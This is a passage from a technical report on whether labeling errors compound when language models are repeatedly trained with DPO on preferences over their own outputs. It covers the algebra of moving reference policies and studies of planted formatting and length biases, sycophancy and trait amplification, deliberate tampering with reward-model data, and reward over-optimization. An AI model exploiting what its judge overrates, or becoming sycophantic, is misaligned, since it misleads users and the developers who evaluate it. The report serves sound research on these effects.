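# Whether label errors compound when language models are repeatedly trained on preferences over their own outputs

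## How training in rounds works and where its labels go wrong

A language model trained only on large amounts of text is good at continuing text but not yet good at answering people. Developers turn it into an assistant in a later phase called post-training, part of which uses comparisons between answers. A labeler, which can be a person but is now often another AI model, looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. An algorithm then makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred one and less likely to write answers like the other.

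Developers can train a model on preferences once, using a stored collection of answer pairs, or in rounds. In each round, the current model writes answers, a labeler compares them, and the model trains on the comparisons. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. Training in rounds is generally called iterative preference optimization. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems rarely stop after one pass, because they keep updating both the preference data and the models that score answers.

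Training in rounds has the practical advantage of using answers the model wrote recently. A stored collection contains answers from another model, and these resemble the model's own answers less and less as training continues. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, the 8-billion-parameter model started with a score of 80.2 on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions. Training it on stored pairs left the score at 80.0, while training the same starting model on its own freshly labeled answers raised it to 86.1.

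Training in rounds works because each updated model supplies the answers for the next batch of labels, but this also means that errors in one round can affect the next. Some labels are wrong, and learning from them makes the model that supplies the next answers slightly worse. Whether the damage grows over further rounds depends on the details of the loop, described below.

### One round, step by step

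The Apertus recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model is about as plain as these loops get:

1. The current model writes 12 answers to each of 256 prompts.
2. A separate AI model, Qwen3.6-27B, scores every answer for helpfulness.
3. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer becomes the winner of a pair and the lowest-scoring answer the loser.
4. The training algorithm updates the model's weights on those 256 pairs, and the next 256 prompts go to the updated model.

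This repeats 948 times in under 12 hours, in a single pass through about 243,000 prompts, so each round lasts less than a minute. Rounds elsewhere are much longer. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of 12,000 examples each on a small Llama model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes developers who have people label the outputs of each week's model, then train on those labels. Evidence from three long rounds doesn't necessarily apply to a thousand short ones, or the reverse.

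Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 12 answers in step 3 gives the model a clear contrast to learn from. But it also means that anything the scorer overrates will appear among the winners more often than it would if the answers were paired at random.

### The preference model, the objective and its solution

Most of the theory rests on one assumption about how labelers choose, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden quality score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one answer to another depend only on the gap between their rewards:

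$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal rewards the labeler tosses a coin. With a gap of 1 the better answer wins about 73% of the time.

The older way to use this is in two stages: fit a reward model to the labels, then train the language model to earn high reward without straying too far. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the second stage maximizes

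$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training (the "policy") and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model it is penalized for moving away from. KL divergence measures, in nats, how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Beta sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it learned from, and without a penalty the policy tends to produce only a few high-reward answers.

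This problem has an exact solution, and most of the theory of repeated training builds on it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through the derivation line by line. Flip the sign and divide by beta, and the quantity to minimize becomes the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Absorb the second term into the first logarithm, add a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one, and what remains is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and a single fixed distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so

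$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

An answer's new probability is its probability under the reference policy times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Halving beta squares that factor. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

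Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses this solution to skip the reward model. Solve the formula for $r$ and the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that into Bradley-Terry, and the prompt term cancels because both answers share a prompt. What is left is a loss that needs only pairs, with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser:

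$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $h(y)$ measures, on a log scale, how much more likely an answer is under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, than under the reference policy. Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and the step is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to the label. The larger step is useful when the label is right, but when the label is wrong and the model had ranked the pair correctly, it pushes the model strongly toward the wrong ranking.

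Real training only approximates the exact solution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states that its theory assumes the exponential formula, while its experiments run a finite number of DPO steps on pairs in which the higher-scoring answer is always labeled the winner. With such deterministic labels, the DPO loss has no finite minimum, so the result depends on when training stops as well as on beta. Lambert also notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, lowering the loser's more, which may shift probability onto answers nobody compared. Beta values also aren't comparable across variants of the loss. The developers of Apertus used 0.1 for training on fresh answers and 25 for a length-normalized loss on stored ones.

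### Who does the labeling

"Judge" here means whatever supplies the labels. The four common arrangements differ mainly in whether the judge can change between rounds and, if so, what changes it.

The simplest judge is a reward model trained beforehand and then left unchanged. Fu and Xue use a 13-billion-parameter one to score the answers in every round. Its quirks stay the same throughout, even as the answers it scores change. Xiong and colleagues point out that a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers tracks true preference well at first, but less well as training moves the policy toward kinds of answers the labels never covered. This leads to reward over-optimization, where the measured reward keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving.

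Developers with money for human labelers can retrain the reward model as they go. Meta did this for Llama 2, and *Llama 2* (2023) attributes improvements in the reward models to new batches of human comparisons. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds and collected new human annotations in each (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It trained the reward model on all the preference data gathered so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. This report uses "fresh labels" to mean new labels like these, from a source that tracks the true preference.

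A separate AI judge costs far less. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists a method called online AI feedback, in which the current model writes two answers and another language model picks one, because people are too expensive to ask at every iteration. The Apertus loop is a version of the same idea.

In the last arrangement, the model labels its own answers, as in self-rewarding language models. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that answers questions about audio clips compares its own lines of reasoning in pairs, and each line's reward is its average verdict against the others. A rule that checks the final answer supplies a second, equally weighted reward. In a self-labeled loop, each update to the model also changes the judge and can change the errors it makes.

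### Three ways for a label to be wrong

The mildest kind of error is the random flip: a label reversed by chance, whatever the two answers contain. Fu and Xue create such flips on purpose, swapping winner and loser with a set probability after the reward model has done its scoring. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. If labelers prefer the better answer with probability $p$ and a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels flip, the training data show the better answer winning with probability

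$$\epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)\,p$$

When one label in ten flips, a 70% preference looks like a 66% preference. The preferred response still wins most comparisons as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but its lead shrinks as more flip and disappears at exactly half, leaving nothing to learn from the labels.

Systematic bias, by contrast, does not average out with more data, because the errors lean the same way every time. Lambert mentions that GPT-4 and similar judges are well known to prefer longer answers and text resembling their own. Some of this bias comes from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) took 2,500 human-labeled comparisons from the dataset used to train four reward models and compared how strongly surface features correlated with the human choices and with the reward models' choices. A modest correlation in the human labels can become much stronger in a model trained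 on them.

The third kind of label error is deliberate corruption, in which someone picks which labels to reverse and so can put a small number of errors where they do the most harm. A small number may be enough. In one experiment, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) trained reward models on datasets in which only some of the pairs tied a chosen bias to answer quality. When 5% of the pairs did so, picking the top-scoring answer from several samples favored the bias about as much as with the original tampered dataset.

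### The reference policy and a running example

A loop with several rounds has to settle which model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is. With a fixed reference, the same starting model plays that part in every round; Xiong and colleagues do it this way. With a moving reference, each round takes the previous round's model, or $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t+1)} = \pi_t$. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain features inside neural networks, is a small example: two rounds of DPO, with the first round's output as the reference for the second. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe two further methods, SPPO and DNO, that also move the reference. (Which weights a round starts from is a separate choice, though it is common to use the last model for both.)

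Xiong and colleagues object to moving the reference model between rounds because the penalty then limits only each step. The steps add up, and after enough of them the reward dominates the final policy as if there had been no penalty.

A small calculation makes this concrete. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, one flawed and one sound, and let $L$ be the log-odds of the flawed answer: the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the sound one. In the exact solution above, $Z(x)$ cancels and a round of training does something very simple to $L$:

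$$L_{\mathrm{new}} = L_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(\text{flawed}) - r(\text{sound})}{\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model writes the flawed answer 10% of the time, so $L = -2.20$. Suppose also that the judge overrates the flawed answer by 0.1, which under Bradley-Terry means preferring it 52.5% of the time. With beta at 0.1, one round adds 1 to $L$.

| After round | $L$, fixed reference | Flawed answers | $L$, moving reference | Flawed answers |
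|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 10% | −2.20 | 10% |
| 1 | −1.20 | 23% | −1.20 | 23% |
| 2 | −1.20 | 23% | −0.20 | 45% |
| 3 | −1.20 | 23% | 0.80 | 69% |

Both loops make the same jump in the first round, with a KL divergence of only about 0.07 nats. After that, the loop with the fixed reference stays at a fixed point, where further rounds don't change it, while the loop with the moving reference keeps climbing. Three rounds with a moving reference are equivalent to one round with a third of the beta. The calculation is the same whether the judge is right or wrong, so if the judge had favored the sound answer 52.5% of the time, the loop with the moving reference would have eliminated the flaw at the same pace.

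The example assumes an unchanging judge, exact optimization and just two answers, and real loops violate all of these.

### What counts as compounding

Label errors compound when a flaw that the labels favor becomes more frequent over rounds of training, beyond what one round with the same labels would produce. By this definition, the flaw in the table compounds only under the moving reference, although it more than doubles under both kinds.

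Errors that persist and errors that compound are easy to confuse because both are still present at the end. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, distinguish them by planting a trait such as sycophancy in a model, retraining it repeatedly on its own outputs, and scoring the trait out of 100 after each cycle. They call a rise in the score "amplification", a level score "maintenance" and a fall "decay". A run counts as amplification only if its score is at least 15 points above the seeded model's in the fourth cycle or later. This is slightly looser than the definition above, because it would include a trait that rose 20 points in the first cycle and then stayed level.

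That hypothetical jump, in which a model learns an error in full in one round, is the second thing to keep separate from compounding. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) documents something close to it in the open model OLMo 3. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled in a single DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. This serious flaw arose without repeated rounds of preference training. Papers often use the word "amplification" without making this distinction. *Alignment Tampering*, for instance, applies it to a bias that rose from 10.0% of answers in a clean starting model to 21.4% in its best later checkpoint. Comparing two points cannot show whether the bias rose all at once or gradually.

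Compounding label errors can also be confused with a general loss of quality or diversity. Models trained repeatedly on machine-written text can drift away from the original data and lose variety. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reviews the literature on this "model collapse". A collapsing model may become dull and repetitive without showing any particular flaw more often, and a model can grow steadily more flattering while its prose stays fluent, so Roe and colleagues score coherence separately from the trait. Fu and Xue instead report win rates, the share of comparisons that the trained model wins against its starting point. With one label in ten flipped, the win rate of ordinary iterative DPO went from 56.8% to 61.5% and then back to 59.7% over three rounds, while without added flips it rose every round. The flips had done some harm by the third round, but a win rate doesn't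 show which flaw grew, and random flips favor no particular flaw.

There are three views of what happens in practice. The first is that label errors compound, because each round trains on answers from a model that earlier errors have already skewed. The second is that errors fade or persist unchanged, because random mistakes cancel out, correct labels keep correcting the model, or the model fully learns a bias in a single round. The third is that errors may grow for a while, but only up to a limit set by the penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

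## The case that label errors compound

Label errors can compound even if the judge never gets worse. If the judge makes the same small mistake in every round, and each round takes the previous round's model as its baseline, the mistake compounds like interest, with the same rate applied to a larger balance each time. This version of the argument requires no feedback between model and judge, and it follows in a few lines from the exact solution in the previous section.

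### The recursion

One round of exact training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. With a moving reference, the reference policy for round $t+1$ is $\pi_t$, so a judge whose rewards stay the same gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Replace $\pi_t$ by its own expression in terms of $\pi_{t-1}$, carry on back to the starting model, and the factors multiply:

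$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(T\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Now sort the answers to a prompt into those with some flaw and those without it. Suppose the judge scores every flawed answer $s$ higher than every sound one and makes no other distinction. The log-odds of the flaw then rise by the same amount in every round:

$$L_{t+1} = L_t + \frac{s}{\beta}, \qquad L_T = L_0 + \frac{T s}{\beta}$$

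Keep $s$ and beta at 0.1, as in the previous section's example, but start with a flaw present in 20% of the model's answers.

| After round | $L$ | Odds of the flaw | Flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.85 | 65% |
| 3 | 1.61 | 5.02 | 83% |
| 4 | 2.61 | 13.6 | 93% |
| 5 | 3.61 | 37.1 | 97% |

The share would stop at 40% if the reference were fixed, but with a moving reference its odds multiply by about 2.7 each round. Each round moves the policy at most about 0.12 nats from the previous model, so a developer who watches only the KL divergence within each round would see nothing alarming, even though the policy is 1.45 nats from where it started by round five.

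Because the log-odds of a flawed answer grow linearly, the share of flawed answers follows an S-curve, and a rare flaw can stay rare for a while. At this pace, a flaw that starts in 0.1% of answers is in about 2% after three rounds and about half after seven.

If a flaw lowers the judge's score for an answer by $q$ and the judge's error raises it by $e$, then $s$ is the net effect, $e - q$. When $q$ is larger than $e$, the same recursion drives the flaw out despite the judge's error. The argument is therefore strongest for flaws that lower the score only slightly, such as needless formatting or padding, and weaker for flaws that the judge penalizes heavily. Real quality also grows by the same rule, so benchmark scores can improve every round while a flaw spreads.

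### A bias planted on purpose

In the most informative test, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024, *From Lists to Emojis*) put a known bias into a judge and then measured how much of it reached the model.

Researchers started with UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers scored by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained the formats they wanted to study. They trained a reward model on the rest and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one version used a list. The reward model scored the list version higher 51% of the time, which is close to chance. They then added a few similar pairs to the training data, always labeling the list version as better. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model scored the list version higher 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, the figure was 77.5%, and doubling the share to 1.4% added only two more points. For bold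 text, adding 0.7% of such pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

(These figures count how often the reward model ranked the formatted version higher, whatever the margin. They show that the bias is strong, but they can't be converted into a value of $s$.)

For the training loop, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model whose training data included both 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. It preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80%. They used it to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had so far learned only from example answers. They chose this version over Meta's own chat version because the chat version already uses both formats heavily.

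One experiment split 60,000 prompts into three sets of 20,000, one per round. In each round, DPO trained the current model on its own answers, ranked by a reward model, with the previous round's model as the reference policy. For comparison, a second model was trained with a single run of DPO over all 60,000 prompts, using only the starting model's answers. Both versions queried the reward model the same number of times. A third model was trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores fresh answers continuously during training.

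| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one pass over 60,000 prompts | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds of 20,000 | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The last column comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The results here are corrected for answer length.

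Comparing the iterative model with the one-pass model tests for compounding, not just bias transfer. After its first round, which used a third of the prompts, the iterative model was already about as biased as the one-pass model, so tripling the data from the starting model had added little bias. The second and third rounds used no more data than the one-pass run, but they raised the share of answers with bold text from roughly 4% to 27%, which meets the previous section's definition of compounding.

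After the first round, however, the bias grew more slowly than the recursion predicts. If the first round ended with the same bias as the one-pass model, it raised the log-odds of bold text by about 2.5, and the next two rounds together added about 2.1. For lists, the first round added about 0.8 and the next two together added about 0.4. With a constant $s/\beta$, the two later rounds together would have added twice as much as the first. The bias therefore kept growing, but at less than half the initial rate per round. Real DPO runs stop well short of the exact solution or go well beyond it, depending on the learning rate and the number of steps, and a few runs aren't enough to determine which departure from the theory caused the slowdown.

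The win rate followed a similar course. It was 20.7% after round one, about the same as the one-pass model's, and rose to 28.3% and then 33.1% in the next two rounds. By that measure alone, the loop was going well.

The iterative and one-pass versions of the experiment differ both in the reference policy and in whose answers the judge compares. Zhang and colleagues ran no loop with fresh answers and a fixed reference, which would have separated the two effects. They attribute the growth to the online methods' continued exploration, which lets the model find and exploit what the reward model overrates. Under the recursion, the growth would come from the reference policy instead. The results fit either explanation.

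They also did not run this loop with an untreated reward model, so some of the growth may not have come from the planted pairs. They list an iterative DPO model that an earlier project had trained from the same starting point, using an untampered reward model trained on more preference data. That model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, so ordinary biases are apparently enough to produce frequent bolding.

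### Answers that grow longer

Length is a convenient flaw to track because it is easy to count and many judges already overrate it. The best-known figure comes from *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which applied three rounds of DPO to OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. In each round, a frozen 34-billion-parameter reward model was the judge and the latest model was the reference policy. The average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,376 characters for the starting model to about 5,600 by the third round, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's.

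Most of the increase in length came after the first round. Liu and colleagues also tested the loop with a length penalty that began in the second round, so its first-round model, whose answers averaged 2,058 characters, was trained without the penalty. Over the next two rounds, the unpenalized loop added about 3,500 characters, whereas answers from the penalized third-round model averaged 2,045. The first round isn't strictly comparable with the later ones, because its pairs came from an existing dataset rather than the model's own answers.

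Some of the extra length may have been useful, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.7% to 45.5%. But the raw win rate reached 57.6%, so correcting for length removed about 12 points of apparent quality. Between one and three rounds of DPO, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, fell from 22.1% to 18.1%, and the score on the conversational benchmark MT-Bench fell from 6.50 to 6.41 out of 10. Liu and colleagues also trained for extra epochs on the first round's pairs and saw no significant gain after the first epoch. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that more answers from the starting model added little.

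That result was from 2024, with one judge and one model. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, found that length grew much more slowly. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 10,000 labeled pairs, then ran four further rounds of 5,000 prompts each, with a small frozen reward model, PairRM, as the judge. Average length was 1,409 characters before the loop began, 1,418 after its first round and 1,709 after its fourth. In a self-labeled version of the loop, it ended at 2,412.

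The rise is modest, but its timing matters more for this question than its size. Almost all of it came after the first round. If the model had learned the bias in full at first exposure, the rise would have come in the first round and then leveled off.

Kim and colleagues also measured drift in qualities other than length. They had GPT-4o infer which quality each answer seemed to aim at in each of five areas, such as whether its style went for clarity or vividness. Then they measured the KL divergence between the resulting mix and the mix in the starting model's answers. By the end of ordinary iterative DPO, the mix had moved clearly away from its starting point, as it had in the self-labeled loop. In both loops, the model's implied preferences also agreed less with human labels on tests of harmlessness and honesty over the rounds. These are broader signs of drift than character counts, but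 a changed mix of styles isn't automatically a worse one, and GPT-4o's guess about an answer's aim is an imprecise measurement.

Standard remedies for length helped only slightly. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward reduced the final average from 1,709 to 1,689 characters, and adding a length term to the DPO loss reduced it to 1,613. The method Kim and colleagues propose, which keeps the mix of qualities close to that in the human data, reduced it to 1,187 and achieved a higher length-controlled win rate than ordinary iterative DPO (15.2% against 13.1%).

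The recursion predicts the direction of drift far better than its speed. One loop quadrupled the length of its answers, while the other lengthened them by a fifth. The judges differed, so $s$ presumably did too. Liu and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher, but they updated only a small set of added weights, so the two rates are hard to compare. Beta doesn't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues used 0.01 in this loop, which on paper is a very weak penalty, while Liu and colleagues chose the best of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 in each round.

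### When the labels follow the model

The judge stayed the same in all these loops. The argument is stronger if the judge's bias grows along with the model's, and Roe and colleagues tested such a loop in 2026. They meant it to represent a company that keeps updating a deployed assistant on feedback from users who reliably prefer the newest version.

Each cycle of the experiment pairs answers from the latest model, labeled as winners, with answers from the original model, labeled as losers. DPO then trains the latest model on those pairs, using that same model as the reference policy. The trait enters only at the start, through 100 pairs whose winning answers display it.

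This rule amounts to a reward that changes from cycle to cycle. Given two answers, one from each model, the odds that a particular one came from the latest model depend on how much likelier the latest model is to write it than the original was. That matches the Bradley-Terry form exactly, with

$$r_j(y) = \log\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For a flaw that splits the answers in two, as before, the judge's bias in cycle $j$ is then $s_j = L_{j-1} - L_0$, which is simply the drift so far. Put that into the recursion and the drift itself multiplies:

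$$L_j - L_0 = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\Big)\big(L_{j-1} - L_0\big)$$

At a beta of 0.1, that is a factor of eleven per cycle. No real run would behave this way, because the algebra assumes unlimited pairs and training to the optimum, while Roe and colleagues used between 40 and 160 pairs per cycle and trained on each pair once. The algebra also predicts runaway growth when every cycle restarts from the original model, but they mostly observed none in that setting. Still, the algebra shows why a trait too weak to measure at first can become measurable later.

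That is roughly what happened. The main series used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the planted trait was a superstitious optimism that Roe and colleagues call "lucky". In every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle, at betas from 0.025 to 0.4, scores for the trait began near the original model's level and then climbed, in some runs to an extreme. Three runs that combined many pairs with a small beta became incoherent. Most runs stayed readable, and the range of plausible next words widened as the trait grew, so the models weren't just repeating a stock phrase. The result was the same when the losing responses came from the model two cycles back instead of the original.

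The same rule, applied to the same model, made other traits grow by very different amounts. A mystical, effusive tone grew strongly and cynicism about human nature grew moderately, while a tendency to give harmful advice hardly moved. Roe and colleagues think more data or harsher settings might change this. Each score rests on only 12 questions.

It is debatable how much of this carries over to ordinary label errors. No judge in the experiment looks at an answer's content, and a real user who liked a cheerful assistant would presumably tire of one that saw omens everywhere. Roe and colleagues concede that people may stop preferring a trait at its extreme. The experiment shows that labels that steadily favor one direction can push a trait a long way before the text breaks down.

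Roe and colleagues also point to a 2024 theoretical result by Ren and colleagues, who treated repeated training as a chain of learners, each taught by the one before. In that framework, biases in the first learner's prior are guaranteed to grow. Ren and colleagues tested this prediction in an experiment on length bias in DPO.

### A case from deployed models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much larger system in which a small scoring error spread over several releases. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and later models used it even more. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets in its audit, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem that contained neither word.

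Users had chosen the Nerdy setting for only 2.5% of responses, but these contained two thirds of all mentions of goblins. During training, though, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. OpenAI suggests that the habit spread through a loop in which the reward favors a playful style, the model writes more creature words, and some of its outputs become training examples for later models, strengthening the habit in those models. Its staff found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model used creature words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

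This case differs from iterative DPO because the rewards came from reinforcement learning and the recycled outputs went largely into supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. GPT-5.5 had also started training before anyone identified the faulty reward, so the reward may have contributed as much to the increase as the recycled text did. The case is still suggestive evidence for the general mechanism. It also shows how such a flaw can look to the company training the model, since this one seemed harmless in any single answer and went unnoticed in the usual evaluations until people began to complain.

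### Accumulation measured and accumulation assumed

Papers on iterative DPO often state as background that errors accumulate, and then offer a method to prevent it. To support that claim, a study has to measure a particular flaw after at least two different numbers of rounds, and preferably compare the results with a one-round control. Zhang and colleagues report both the repeated measurements and the control for formatting. Liu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues report the repeated measurements for length.

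Much other work shows only that a judge's bias passes into a model. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), one round of DPO with labels from a standard reward model raised the average length of a Llama 3 model's answers from 1,968 to 2,368 characters. With a length penalty subtracted from that reward model's scores, the average was 1,881. Only the labels differed between the two runs, so they must have caused the difference. But a single round can't show accumulation, and Shinoda and colleagues don't claim that it does.

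Fu and Xue do claim it. Their account of iterative DPO with a moving reference is that noise in the labels builds up from round to round, and they support it with win rates at five rates of random flipping:

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
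| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

They cite the bottom row as a sign that repeated training amplifies noise. But flipping 70% of the labels adds bias as well as noise, because the worse answer now wins in most pairs. The judge therefore consistently prefers bad answers, and the recursion predicts a steady decline in that case. The 50% row shows the effect of noise alone, since its labels carry no information, and there the win rate fell 1.6 points in three rounds.

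The middle rows are better evidence for Fu and Xue's claim. At 10% and 30%, the labels still favor the better answer, yet the third round undid some or nearly all of the second round's gain. But win rates can't show which flaw was responsible. Fu and Xue mention length bias in their conclusion but don't report answer lengths.

### What the argument has to assume

The recursion requires the judge's net bias to point the same way in every round, but the bias can vary in size. The total drift is then the sum of the steps from each round, $L_T = L_0 + \sum_t s_t/\beta$, and the outcome depends on whether that sum grows without limit. If the judge's bias in the example above halves after each round, the flaw still doubles in the first round, from 20% to 40%, but it stays below 65% however long training continues.

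A frozen reward model comes close to meeting this requirement, because its quirks stay the same even though the answers it scores change. Many judges in common use also share the same quirks. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs that differed only in formatting, it favored the bold version 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75%, counting each tie as half a win. Replacing one such judge with another between rounds might not change the sign of $s$. Retraining the judge on new data can change it. *Alignment Tampering* retrained the reward model after each iteration, and the growth of a planted bias had slowed sharply by the fifth.

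For errors to compound, the reference policy also has to move. Roe and colleagues mostly saw no growth when they restarted each cycle from the original model and used it as the reference. But moving the reference is common practice. Zhang and colleagues did so because earlier work had found that it gives better results on the kind of prompts used in training. One would expect this, because moving the reference lets the policy move further toward whatever the judge rewards.

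## The case that errors fade or merely persist

The recursion in the previous section needs a judge whose bias points the same way every round and a moving reference that lets the steps add up. Two bodies of work suggest that errors often fail to grow anyway. One is a theorem about models that reward themselves, in which the influence of a bad starting model shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds. The other is the large set of experiments in which Roe and colleagues planted traits in models, retrained them on their own outputs, and mostly saw the traits hold steady or decline. (Loops that keep receiving correct labels from outside are a separate case, which a later section takes up.)

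### A guarantee for self-labeled loops

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a self-labeled loop in its barest form. The judge is the model's own probability. In round $t$, an answer earns the reward

$$r_t(y\mid x) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

so an answer scores well if the model was likely to write it in the first place. Each round, the current model writes two answers to each of $n$ prompts, and a DPO-style loss fits the next model to the differences between their rewards. The previous round's model is the reference policy. The reference therefore moves, and no outside label ever enters, which by the previous section's argument ought to be about the worst place for an error to be.

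The reward has some empirical support. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Du and colleagues that raw log-probabilities can outperform trained reward models on reasoning tasks. This can happen when a model tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

The theorem tracks a quantity called the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

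Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's most likely answer to prompt $x$. A model that gives its top answer a probability of one half on every prompt has a condition number of 2, and a completely certain model has a condition number of 1. The number can be very large for long answers, because the probability is that of the whole text. If the most likely next token never has more than a 90% chance, a 100-token answer has a probability of at most $0.9^{100}$, and the inverse of that probability is at least about 37,600.

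A single round can't reliably fix a model like that. For any self-rewarding algorithm, Fu and colleagues construct a hard case in which

$$\Pr_x\left[\pi_1(y_1^*(x)\mid x) \le \tfrac12\right] \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of models that training could produce and the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithms. If $\kappa_0\log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, the trained model stays unsure of its own best answer on a fixed share of prompts, however clever the algorithm. The hard case is artificial. Most of its prompts carry no information, and on the rest the starting model spreads its probability almost evenly over many answers, with one slightly ahead. The threshold of one half matters because, at or below it, greedy decoding (taking the likeliest token at every step) can miss the likeliest complete answer.

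Repeating the round changes the picture. Fu and colleagues bound the share of prompts on which the model still gives its top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less after $T$ rounds. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, that share is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right)$$

The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the run gives its own top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its runner-up. The first term in the brackets is a floor that extra rounds don't lower. The starting model appears only in the second term, whose denominator grows exponentially with the number of rounds. When $nc$ is 10,000, each extra round divides the second term by about ten.

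### Why the starting model drops out

The proof follows the condition number from one round to the next.

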